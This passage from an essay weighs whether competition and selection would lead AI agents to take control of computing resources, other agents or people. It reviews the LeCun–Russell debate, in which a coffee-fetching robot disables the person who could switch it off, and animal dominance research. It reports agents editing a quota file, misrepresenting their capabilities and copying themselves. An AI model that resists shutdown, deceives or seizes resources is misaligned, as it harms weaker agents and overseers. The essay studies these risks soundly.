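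Taking control could spread through a similar side effect. Suppose the company's manager finds the agent that closes the most tickets and gives its prompt to every other agent. If that prompt led the agent to edit the quota file, the manager unknowingly spreads the habit. A manager who checks the permission log first can discard the prompt instead.

### Breeding for obedience

Boudry and Friederich's reply to Hendrycks depends on what that manager does. Many dogs are meek and obedient because people decide which ones breed, and dogs that attack humans are often killed or kept from breeding. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made them less aggressive. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop, release and retire. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly argues that selection for usefulness makes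 AI submissive and sycophantic.

This reply is more reassuring for owners than for weaker agents. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe, because breeders sometimes want aggression. An army could select the most lethal systems, and people have bred fighting dogs to be vicious towards other animals or towards anyone except their guardian. Similarly, the buyer of a commercial agent wants it to obey them, but may also reward it for taking advantage of other people's agents.

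In December 2025 Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, reports that in some runs each employee had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Employees with the stronger model earned more for the same items when selling and paid less when buying. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. These agents only bargained, and the other side could refuse, but the result gives customers a reason to pay for whichever agent extracts more from its counterparts. Pilgrim and colleagues mention an experiment in which Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions. The agents came to misrepresent their capabilities, which won them more contracts.

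Competition can also reward cooperation. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Pilgrim and colleagues also describe, agents played a donation game and the top half of each generation survived. Over ten generations, cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The kind of competition also seems to matter. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, even at moderate pressure, and disappeared when all agents survived and competed for mates. This difference probably reflects how the model reacted to each situation more than selection over generations.

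Boudry and Friederich use aviation to argue that a competitive market can favour restraint. Flying became much safer while airlines fought for market share, because passengers cared about safety and an airline with a bad record could go out of business. But passengers hear about crashes, whereas the employees with weaker agents in Anthropic's marketplace didn't notice their disadvantage and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as those with stronger agents did. People who benefit from an agent that takes control have even less reason to complain.

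Hendrycks answers the dog comparison by arguing that the people who select AI agents, as breeders select dogs, are also competing with each other. A company that retires an agent for taking control may lose business to one that keeps it, and an army that limits its systems may fear losing a war. On this view people still make the choices, but competition leaves them few viable options. Boudry and Friederich reply that regulation and liability can change which options are viable for companies. They also admit that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear power or aircraft because it has many more possible uses.

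In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), says current AI development is a breeder scenario. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex systems can only test behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures, and because the most useful systems tend to be harder to control. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, in one case by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They don't think evolution caused this copying, but they think the copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

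Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. He also says a deployed language model has no stake in its own spread, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That is plausible for the model's parameters, but less so for its prompt. In Pilgrim and colleagues' markets, prompts spread or disappeared according to how much the agents using them earned.

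In the worst case, where AI systems copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time over many generations, both sides expect them to strive for dominance. But Boudry and Friederich doubt that superintelligent systems would leave their successors to blind selection when they could design them. Selection would continue even with design, however. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) points out that the traits of later systems would also depend on which earlier ones succeeded in propagating their descendants.

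### A lead that buys more lead

In the growth example, each type had a constant growth rate. But an early lead can also raise the leader's growth rate, so a trivial difference at the start may decide the outcome.

Suppose the company has only two agents, equally able, and an engineer divides all of each day's computing time between them in proportion to what each produced the day before. If an agent's output is proportional to its hours of computing time raised to the power *k*, then the ratio between the two agents' hours is raised to the power *k* each day.

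If *k* is 1, doubling an agent's hours doubles its output, and an agent that starts with 51% of the time keeps 51%. If *k* is 1.1, doubling the hours multiplies output by 2.14, perhaps because the agent can reuse work between tickets. An agent that starts with 51% then reaches 90% in about 42 days. If *k* is 0.9, doubling the hours multiplies output by only 1.87, and an agent's lead shrinks over time. An agent that starts with 90% is down to 57% after 20 days.

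The agents may also differ slightly in ability, so that one produces 10% more than the other from the same hours. With *k* at 1.1, the stronger agent never catches up if the weaker one starts with more than about 72% of the time. With *k* at 0.9, the stronger agent overtakes from any starting point and settles at 72% of the time. An early lead can therefore keep a less able agent ahead when returns increase, and even when returns diminish, a 10% difference in output can produce a much larger difference in resources.

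Agent economies could have increasing returns if people who get good deals spend the profits on better agents, which then get even better deals. An agent that is far enough ahead might also gain influence over the engineer's rule.

The same issue divides people who expect one dominant AI from those who expect many. Those who expect one argue that an AI that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, and so pulls away from its rivals. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks many competing AIs are more likely. He expects intelligence to bring diminishing returns, which corresponds to a *k* below 1, and hardware to limit how fast any system can grow. The gaps between competitors are also narrow, so rivals would probably reach similar capabilities before a leader could double its capabilities enough times to pull away.

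### Coalitions and outside rules

Weaker agents can also combine against a leader. Millidge treats such coalitions as a correction, much like the balance of power between states. Hendrycks suggests that people help AI agents form a coalition, modelled on the way members of human bands join forces against a would-be ruler. He adds that the coalition would be useless against an agent stronger than all the others combined.

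That leaves a limited time to act. In the growth example, the faster type passes a quarter of all computing power in round 76 and half in round 99. For those 23 rounds the threat is obvious and the others together still have more computing power, but each would rather leave the resisting to the rest. Millidge thinks much depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in cyberwarfare. If attacking takes few resources, a leader could disable its rivals one at a time before they organise. Even a successful coalition leaves many agents competing, which Millidge says could wear away their values. The coalition may stop one agent from ruling while grabbing continues to spread among its members.

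Outside rules can change which type grows faster. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a framework in which selection favours whatever behaviour has the highest compounded growth over the long run, allowing for risk. Suppose inspectors confiscate 80% of the faster type's computing power in one round out of twenty, on average. In the other rounds it grows by 10% as before. Its average growth is 5.5% a round, still higher than the slower type's 5%. But it needs 17 good rounds to recover from each confiscation, and its compounded growth is only about 1% a round, so the slower type outgrows it over the long run.

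The penalty works because it hits the whole type at once. If inspectors catch a different twentieth of its agents every round, the losses average out and the type grows by a steady 5.5%. It still reaches half the total, but takes nearly a thousand rounds instead of 99.

According to the HUN-REN Centre, Müller and his co-authors want humans to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems. Boudry thinks they exaggerate how close the danger is but supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. Regulators would still need to know which systems such rules cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable tests of when a deployment has become able to evolve. Enforcement could be even harder when agents belong to different companies. Baronchelli expects a few platforms to govern their own agents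 tightly, but nobody to be able to settle disputes between them. A weak agent on one platform would then have little protection from a strong agent on another.

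## The objection that dominance is a human trait

Many people who reject forecasts of an AI takeover argue that the wish to rank above others comes from being human, or from being a certain kind of animal, and that intelligence alone would not give it to a machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, finds an evolutionary version of this argument in six chains from five speakers. In another version, the wish comes from human limitations and human history. An AI agent without this wish could still take computing time from others because it needs the time for a task, or because competition has spread the habit.

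### Dominance as an evolved drive

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador set out the evolutionary version in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal. It supplies the means, and the goal has to come from somewhere else.
2. In people, the wish to dominate comes from evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and social dominance helped them to reproduce.
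3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, so they lack the survival instinct that leads to this wish.
4. People choose the goals that AI systems serve, and they won't choose domination.
5. So greater intelligence will not make an AI system want to dominate.
6. So AI systems are unlikely to end up ruling us by accident.

Premise 1 is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, so both sides start from a similar premise. The argument also allows that intelligence can help an agent that already wants power. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns and claws, which are useful to an animal but do not create a drive to dominate, and they accept that intelligence was key to social dominance among our ancestors.

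In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) accuses pessimists about AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He finds it telling that they rarely imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

These writers and their allies disagree about where the drive to dominate comes from. Pinker attributes it to natural selection acting on testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In a 2023 social media post, LeCun attributed it to life in hierarchical groups. He wrote that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have the drive, while orangutans, though clever, lack it because they are not social. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* attributes it to competition for resources, which would affect any system that evolved by natural selection. Boudry and Friederich likewise think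 that intelligent aliens might well want power, because natural selection almost certainly produced them or their makers.

If the drive for dominance depends on hormones, AI agents won't have it. If it comes from competing for resources over many generations, some AI agents might acquire something similar, since they can compete for computing time. If it comes from living in groups, developers who put agents into teams should watch for it, although a new team of agents has no evolutionary history of competing for rank.

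LeCun's 2023 post also compared future AI to the staff of politicians and business leaders, who are often smarter than their boss and mostly don't want their boss's job. He wrote that we will design AI to be like them. The comparison shows that people can work for someone less capable than they are, but it allows for some staff who do want the job. A leader with a hundred brilliant advisers has a problem if one of them wants to take over, or if the leader can no longer understand their advice well enough to reject it.

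### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the 2019 article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the comments, in which several AI researchers argued about it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a toy decision problem in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would interfere. Russell pointed out that nobody had given the robot hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

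This applies the argument that control is useful for almost any goal to a single errand. It is compatible with premises 1 to 5 but counts against the step from 5 to 6, because a robot with no wish to dominate still disables someone.

Zador questioned whether switching off the person is the robot's best solution. He argued that a robot that isn't all-powerful risks retaliation, possibly from other robots that people have built for protection, while an all-powerful one could instead put a force field around its off switch, for example. LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective.

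To illustrate these replies with invented figures, suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch it off first.

| What the robot does | Average points |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0.99 |
| Presses the button, with no safeguards | 1 |
| Presses the button, with a 5% chance that others stop it | 0.95 |
| Presses the button, after cutting that chance to 0.5% | 0.995 |
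| Presses the button, with a penalty of 0.02 in its objective | 0.98 |
| Shields its off switch, which nobody has thought to penalise | 1 |

Zador's retaliation protects the person only until the robot gets better at avoiding it. The robot then becomes more dangerous because its ability has improved, though its goal is the same. LeCun's penalty works at any level of ability, but only for the actions it covers. Russell replied to Zador that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot that prevents anyone from switching it off. Richard Mallah, who also took part, said there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before it is safe enough.

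LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to preserve itself after it delivers the coffee, and that its makers can add new terms to its objective when it misbehaves. He said that even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack, and that a second machine built only to neutralise it would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are too weak to matter. He called them much weaker drives than hardwired objectives, and cited as evidence that non-social animals such as orangutans don't dominate others. This is his most direct reply to Russell, but it fits badly with what he said about human law. He wrote that laws give people instrumental goals, such as not stealing, because people want to avoid punishment. If the desire to avoid punishment keeps most of us from stealing, instrumental goals can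 be fairly strong.

Both sides made some concessions. Zador agreed that value alignment, meaning giving machines goals that match human values, is important and unsolved, though he thought talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues. LeCun agreed that designing good objectives is hard, and that designers must be able to update them because they can't predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives. Bengio, trying to summarise the dispute, accepted that people have much more control over a machine's objective than over another person's. Russell conceded little, and nobody argued that machines would have an innate desire for power.

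LeCun said the remaining disagreement was over whether anyone would inadvertently build a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could change. He doubted it. As an example of successful correction, he cited his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. Bengio worried about having enough time to make corrections. He argued that smarter agents exploit a flawed objective more easily and that more powerful ones do more damage before anyone can react.

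Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, later complained on his site TurnTrout that the participants had missed the real question, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy, or that training produces it. Russell had shown that a harmless-looking goal can make harm the best plan. Zador thought that the situations in which killing everyone is the best plan are vanishingly rare. Both claims can be true. Most of the harms that matter for weaker agents, such as losing computing time, are much less drastic than killing everyone, and neither claim establishes how often they would be part of the best plan.

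Suppose the person in the robot's story is replaced by a weak AI agent that sometimes blocks the kitchen door, and the robot can disable it. The robot has the same reason to press the button, but there may be fewer safeguards. Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being but doesn't cover injuring another robot.

LeCun's 2019 case also depended partly on the state of the technology. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous then, since systems first learned to optimise an objective and then carried out the task with no way to deviate spontaneously. Pinker likewise expected slow progress to leave plenty of time for safeguards, and asked why an AI system would want to disable them. The agents on Bengio's list of incidents had an ordinary reason to get around a safeguard, since it kept them from getting a better result.

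### Hardwired or learned

LeCun still held this view in February 2026, when he said at a conference in India that machines will desire domination only "if we hardwire it into them", according to ThePrint's *Why ‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun isn’t worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026). He added that of course we won't do that.

Critics can accept that the drive is absent by default and still reject the argument. A language model could pick up a tendency to dominate from human writing or from the rewards used in training, without anyone programming it. This challenges premises 3 and 4, because an AI system would need neither ancestors nor a malicious designer to acquire the trait. Carlsmith adds that some proposed ways of training AI resemble evolution in some ways. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he developed his selection argument, Hendrycks goes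 further and expects evolutionary pressures on AI agents to become intense.

LeCun may have machines other than language models in mind. He doesn't think language models will lead to superintelligence, and his company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" that he says will be more controllable. In the 2019 exchange, he imagined machines whose handlers could modify their objectives directly. The word "hardwiring" fits such machines better than it fits language models.

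Carlsmith also describes a stronger version of the objection, which does not assume that AI lacks the trait by default. Evolution was not directed at producing animals that don't seek power, and it often favored those that do. Developers can aim for AI systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, and training them may not be very hard. This version of the objection depends on how well training works, including attempts to make AI submissive, rather than on where human ambition came from. As with breeding AI for obedience, success might help people more than it helps weaker agents.

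### Dominance as a product of human limits and history

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a different case in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his book on intelligence. He writes that AI agents "are not fellow apes vying for status". He describes a dominance hierarchy as a trick that lets aggressive animals of one species live together. The animals compete for food and mates, and avoid constant squabbling by agreeing on who would win a fight. He sees no reason to extend this to relations between species, and asks whether farmers dominate wheat or wheat dominates farmers.

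Carlsmith mentions versions of the objection that attribute human power-seeking more directly to culture or the economic system. He finds a hint of this in a 2016 piece by Maciej Cegłowski, a software developer, who called Bostrom's list of convergent goals a "quasi-sociopathic checklist" that AI believers in Silicon Valley seem to follow. Cegłowski states the social explanation more bluntly than Agüera y Arcas does, but applies it only to one small group.

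Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, add a claim about how intelligence grows. Combining these ideas gives an argument like this:

1. Dominance hierarchies help animals of the same species to live together when they want the same scarce things.
2. People go on competing for power because some goods are scarce, because they can't rely on rivals to hold back, and because they have inherited institutions that reward competition.
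3. AI agents don't want food, mates or status, and they depend on human society.
4. Large increases in intelligence have come mostly from individuals cooperating in larger units.
5. So more intelligent AI will probably consist of many cooperating minds, without one that rules the rest.

The evidence for premise 4 is partly historical. Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, that language let knowledge accumulate over generations, and that writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to do things no member understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without knowing what the accounts did for the economy. Evans and colleagues also cite their own research on the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which work through hard problems by generating debates between different perspectives. Encouraging these debates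 made the models more accurate.

Agüera y Arcas also rejects the assumption that intelligent agents maximise a single quantity. He cites experiments from 1969 in which Amos Tversky offered people pairs of gambles where the bigger prize had a lower chance of winning and a lower expected payoff. People generally chose the bigger prize when the two gambles were similar, but the smaller prize when comparing the gambles with the largest and smallest prizes. Their preferences were circular, so no single score could describe them. If AI agents are like this, proofs about agents that maximise a reward may not describe them well. However, extra computing time can still be useful for most of an agent's aims even when those aims compete, and a company that ranks its agents by how many tickets they close is pushing them towards a single score.

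Four speakers in *Why They Disagree* make a related argument, that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals and outgrow narrow, competitive motives. This is hard to reconcile with the evolved-drive argument, because if intelligence does not give a system goals, as Zador and LeCun say, it does not give a system wise goals either.

The human-limits argument is strongest for AI and people, because they need different things. Two AI agents may need the same thing. The agents in the ticket example have to work together and share a fixed budget, so any hour one agent uses is unavailable to the others. Agüera y Arcas says animals form hierarchies under similar conditions, except that animals also compete for mates.

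In such a situation, a weaker agent can benefit from deferring even if neither agent wants rank. Suppose two agents want the same hour of computing time, which is worth 3 points to either of them. If they fight over it, each loses 2 points, and the stronger one wins nine times in ten. On average, the stronger agent gains 0.7 points by fighting and the weaker one loses 1.7. The weaker agent does better by giving way, and after enough disputes it may do so without a fight. That would be a dominance relation, and it doesn't require either agent to have a drive for dominance. A rule that splits the hour fairly would prevent it, but someone has to make and enforce that rule.

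### Cooperation and control together

Even if premise 4 is entirely right, premise 5 may not follow. People who cooperate closely can use their combined strength against outsiders. Agüera y Arcas himself mentions colonial powers that tried to erase indigenous cultures, and those powers depended on a great deal of cooperation at home. Similarly, four AI agents could share their work with one another and shut out a fifth. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue that the ability to model other minds makes advanced cooperation possible, but they also say this ability has a Machiavellian side.

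Control can also grow inside the cooperating group. Agüera y Arcas contrasts New Yorkers, who are specialised and can't survive alone, with the Pirahã of the Amazon, who share resources readily and have no social hierarchy. He says specialisation made humanity collectively superintelligent. But, following the anthropologist James C. Scott, he also stresses that farming badly damaged individual health and freedom, and says that most people escaped serfdom and misery only in the last century or two. So the history he uses to show the power of cooperation includes long periods when some cooperators controlled others.

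In *What Is Intelligence?*, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas discuss whether a new kind of entity must replace the old. Agüera y Arcas calls the fear that it must "dominance-hierarchy thinking" and observes that bacteria are still here billions of years after more complex cells appeared, though he grants that there have also been aggressive symbioses and mass die-offs. But a species can survive and still lose control to another. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* notes that tigers and gorillas now depend entirely on people for their survival. People gained that power without joining a gorilla hierarchy, and most have no desire to outrank gorillas.

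Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* reports that he defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future. This definition, like the one Patel recalled, partly builds power into intelligence. If other agents are part of that future, influencing it may well include influencing them.

Evans and colleagues expect AI agents to create subordinate groups to work on parts of a problem, and they count hierarchy among the features of effective teams. They also say that "power must check power" and want governments to have AI systems that audit the AI systems of companies and of other branches of government. These checks would be unnecessary if control could not concentrate among cooperating agents.

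LeCun's defences against a rogue AI also involve machines controlling other machines. In 2019 he compared them to a police force with jurisdiction over AI systems only. The policing machine would win because it was specialised, so it might be less capable overall than the machine it controlled. Its authority would be assigned to it, and it would need no ambition.

If the evolved-drive argument is sound, intelligence does not entail a dominance drive, so an agent's high intelligence does not by itself show that it wants to dominate others. Finding one highly intelligent creature without the drive would establish the same point. The human-limits argument, if sound, also shows that AI agents need not repeat the history of human hierarchies.

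Control can accumulate even without a drive to dominate, because it helps with a task, because competition rewards it, or because a company keeps handing decisions to its best agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the first point without referring to hostility or ambition. It adds that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power, and that the outcome depends on the system and its constraints.

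## What animals and human societies show about intelligence and dominance

In a Scientific American article, Zador and LeCun cite orangutans and female Asian elephants as intelligent animals that they think care little for dominance. They write that dominance-seeking seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence, and that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Research mostly supports their description of how these animals behave, but gives less support to their explanation.

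### Elephants that can walk away

According to Zador and LeCun, female Asian elephants live in tightly cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. De Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer compared wild females in a Sri Lankan park with African savannah elephants in Kenya in *Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (2016). In Sri Lanka, they recorded which elephants displaced others at food or water, chased them or laid a trunk over their backs, and which backed away.

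To test whether these encounters formed a hierarchy, the researchers looked at sets of three animals. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, the three form a ranking. If C beats A instead, they form a cycle. Six of the eight possible results are rankings, so even if coin tosses decided every contest, three quarters of the trios would form rankings on average. A real hierarchy has to produce a clearly higher share.

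| | Asian elephants, Sri Lanka | African savannah elephants, Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall per year | 1,510 mm | 350 mm |
| Hours spent following individual animals | 1,923 | 1,161 |
| Dominance interactions | 75, among 74 females | 264, among 66 females |
| Ranking of individuals | No clearer than chance | Clear |
| Ranking by age | Weak | Clear |
| Ranking by social unit | None | Clear |

So Zador and LeCun are roughly right about the lack of hierarchy, but "tightly cooperative groups" is a poor description. The Sri Lankan females kept splitting into smaller parties and rejoining. De Silva and colleagues think this lets them do without ranks, because food is plentiful and an elephant that meets a rival can go elsewhere.

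The comparison covers only one population of each elephant species, so it can't separate the effect of habitat from that of six million years of separate evolution. A researcher quoted by Mongabay (2016) also warned that elephants may settle their ranks through scent, very low sounds or slight changes of posture that people don't notice.

Female African elephants, which Zador and LeCun don't mention, are a problem for any attempt to link intelligence with a lack of hierarchy. Archie, Morrison and colleagues (2006), in *Dominance rank relationships among wild female African elephants, Loxodonta africana*, found that older, larger females consistently dominated younger, smaller ones within families in Kenya and Tanzania. A difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain the contrast with Sri Lanka's elephants. Food supply doesn't fully explain it either, since theory predicted that animals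 living on abundant, widely spread food would have no settled hierarchy. De Silva and colleagues suggest that water may be the scarce resource for some large grazing animals. Similarly, a research team described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Male elephants queue in dry times* expected males to form a strict order of rank when resources were short.

### Orangutans that seldom meet

Female orangutans rarely fight. *Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans* draws on nine years and more than 22,300 hours of observation, and Orangutan Republik counts 29 aggressive encounters in that study, or about one every 770 hours. The females also avoided each other, which made them less likely to arrive at a tree that another had just stripped of fruit. Because they seldom meet, they have few chances to show whether they want to dominate.

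Zoos house orangutans together, so that explanation doesn't apply to captive ones. In *Conflict resolution in socially housed Sumatran orangutans (Pongo abelii)*, aggression was rare even though the researchers defined it broadly. This supports Zador and LeCun better than the field data do. Observers couldn't identify a cause for most of the aggression between females, so it may have involved relationships that they didn't understand.

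*The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec, Kunz and colleagues, 2016) describes how a wild female orangutan and a male partner killed another female in Borneo. The attack lasted 33 minutes, according to Scientific American's *Deadly Orangutan Attack*. Researchers had previously seen only six attacks between females in that population, none of which caused visible injuries, according to IBTimes UK's *Indonesia*. The killing shows that an animal that rarely fights may do so when it has a stronger ally, though a single case doesn't make orangutans despotic.

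### Size, allies and testosterone

Zador and LeCun infer the role of testosterone from differences between the sexes. Male elephants fight for mates, male orangutans occasionally do, and females mostly don't. But in many primates, females dominate males. Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025) collected data on 121 species for *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*. They could classify 151 populations by how often each sex won contests against the other. Males won more than 90% of these contests in 25 populations, females did in 20, and neither sex did in the other 106.

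Body size mattered most when the difference was large. In species where the sexes were the same size, females typically won 84% of contests with males. With moderate differences, either sex could win most contests, but once males were more than 50% heavier, they usually dominated. Dominance also occurred in solitary species, contrary to what LeCun's remark about orangutans might suggest. Females won an average of 82% of contests with males in those species, compared with 18% in species that live in groups.

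Huchard and colleagues counted contests but did not measure hormones, so testosterone may still play a part. Sapolsky (2026), in *Testosterone is grossly misunderstood*, writes that it neither ensures dominance nor simply triggers aggression. Females can also have strict ranks. Wittig and Boesch (2003), in *Food Competition and Linear Dominance Hierarchy among Female Chimpanzees*, found a linear hierarchy among 11 females in Côte d'Ivoire. Males may fight harder because they have more to win. Pusey, Murray and colleagues (2008), in *Severe aggression among female Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii at Gombe National Park, Tanzania*, point out that a male who defeats his rivals may gain many more mates, while a female needs food over many years and rarely gains much from a single fight.

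The most useful comparison is between chimpanzees and bonobos, which are each other's closest relatives. Males are larger than females in both species. Male chimpanzees dominate all the females, but in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that male bonobos gave way in 61% of 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. The figure ranged from 18% to 100% depending on the community and the year, so species alone didn't determine which sex had power.

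Surbeck and colleagues tested three explanations for how females gain power over males. Females might gain rank because males wear each other down by fighting, which should happen more in groups with many males. They might gain bargaining power when several are fertile at once and no male can guard them all. Or they might form coalitions against males. Only the third explanation fitted the data. Females had more power where they formed coalitions more often, and 85% of their coalitions targeted males. The detailed analysis covered only 15 community-years, and the link between coalitions and power was weaker in some versions of the statistical model. Still, the study describes physically weaker individuals gaining power over stronger ones by acting together, as Hendrycks and Millidge hope weaker AI agents might.

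Wolves are a less clear example of a drive to dominate than LeCun implied when he listed them among animals that have one. In *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (1999), the biologist David Mech described a typical wild pack as a family in which the parents guide their offspring. The familiar picture of wolves fighting to become the alpha came largely from captive packs, where people had put unrelated adults together.

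### Lasting deference between equals

Hens and many fish have small brains but form strict dominance hierarchies. In *Individual Differences Versus Social Dynamics in the Formation of Animal Dominance Hierarchies*, Ivan Chase and colleagues (2002) let groups of four cichlid fish settle their ranks, separated them for two weeks, then put the same four back together. Nearly every group formed a strict order both times, but in most groups some of the fish changed places. The fish's own qualities had some effect on their ranks but did not fully determine them.

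The hawk-dove game shows why animals might form such an order. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in 1973 to explain why animals so often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two equally strong individuals want a prize worth 2 points. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk or shares with another dove. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time, and the loser loses 4 points from injury. A hawk therefore averages (2 − 4)/2 = −1 against another hawk.

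| Own strategy | Points against a hawk | Points against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a fraction *p* of the population plays hawk. A hawk then averages 2 − 3*p* points and a dove averages 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one half. If 60% play hawk, hawks average 0.2 and doves 0.4, so hawks become less common. If 40% play hawk, hawks average 0.8 and doves 0.6, so hawks become more common. The population settles at half hawks, with everyone averaging 0.5 points and a quarter of all meetings ending in a fight.

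Individuals can do better by following an arbitrary cue, such as who reaches the prize first. Under this rule, the first to arrive plays hawk and the second plays dove, so nobody fights, and an individual that arrives first half the time averages 1 point. Against partners who follow the rule, an individual that always plays hawk gets 2 when it is first and −1 when it is second, an average of 0.5. One that always plays dove also averages 0.5. So nobody gains by breaking the rule, even though arriving first has nothing to do with strength.

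If the cue is permanent, such as which of the two joined the group first, the newcomer gives way every time. It earns nothing, but it would average −1 if it fought. This is a dominance relation, even though the individual it defers to is no stronger or cleverer. Unlike the weaker agent in the earlier dispute over an hour of computing time, which gave way because it would probably lose, the newcomer would have an even chance of winning a fight.

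Deference is less secure if the cue is who won last time. One win would reverse the ranks, so a loser with at least two more contests to come does better on average by fighting again. The order lasts if the winner will go on fighting even after a defeat, or if losing itself makes an animal more likely to lose next time. Surbeck and colleagues describe evidence for this effect of losing in animals, though it didn't explain female power in the bonobos they studied.

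Greater intelligence isn't always an advantage in this game. A commenter on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* describes it by its other name, Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve beats a rational opponent. Likewise, a simple agent that will keep demanding the same hour of computing time whatever happens might get it from a more capable agent that can work out what it would lose in a conflict. The simple agent benefits from having fewer options, although having more is usually better.

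### Intelligence and leadership among people

The animal comparisons mostly concern whole species. The causal claim is also about individuals: does the more capable member of a group end up in charge? For people, psychologists have a rough answer. Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and Leadership*, combined 151 samples covering some 40,000 people. Intelligence and leadership had a correlation of 0.21 after correction for measurement error, and 0.27 after a further correction for the limited range of intelligence in the samples. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

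A correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership is weak. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also score higher on leadership about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So Zador and LeCun's claim that power-seekers are rarely the smartest is compatible with a small advantage for intelligence. Judge and his co-authors found a stronger correlation when other people rated a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a test, perhaps because leaders seem more intelligent once they are in charge.

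The advantage of intelligence may also run out at high levels. John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, gave an intelligence test to 379 mid-level managers and asked people who worked with them to rate their leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120, then fell. Simonton had predicted a peak about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average, reasoning that people find it hard to follow someone whose thinking is too far from their own. This is one study, and it measured how people judged their managers. Those judgments matter when a leader needs willing followers, but an AI agent that has the password to the quota file can control other agents even if they don't understand it.

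Fear and respect can both bring influence. In *Two Ways to the Top* (2013), Joey Cheng, Jessica Tracy and colleagues asked 191 students to rank items by how useful they would be to a crew stranded on the moon, first alone and then in small groups of strangers. The students then rated one another on prestige and on dominance, meaning how forceful and intimidating they were. Members who scored high on either pulled the group's answer closer to their own, but only the prestigious members were well liked. In a second study, eye tracking showed that 59 people watching clips of the groups looked longer at dominant and prestigious members than at others.

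The researchers observed dominance and prestige rather than assigning them, so an unmeasured trait, such as talkativeness, might explain part of the influence. The groups were also short-lived, and members had little that anyone could threaten. Even so, the results show that influence over a group's decision is not by itself evidence of control.

### Small differences and large ones

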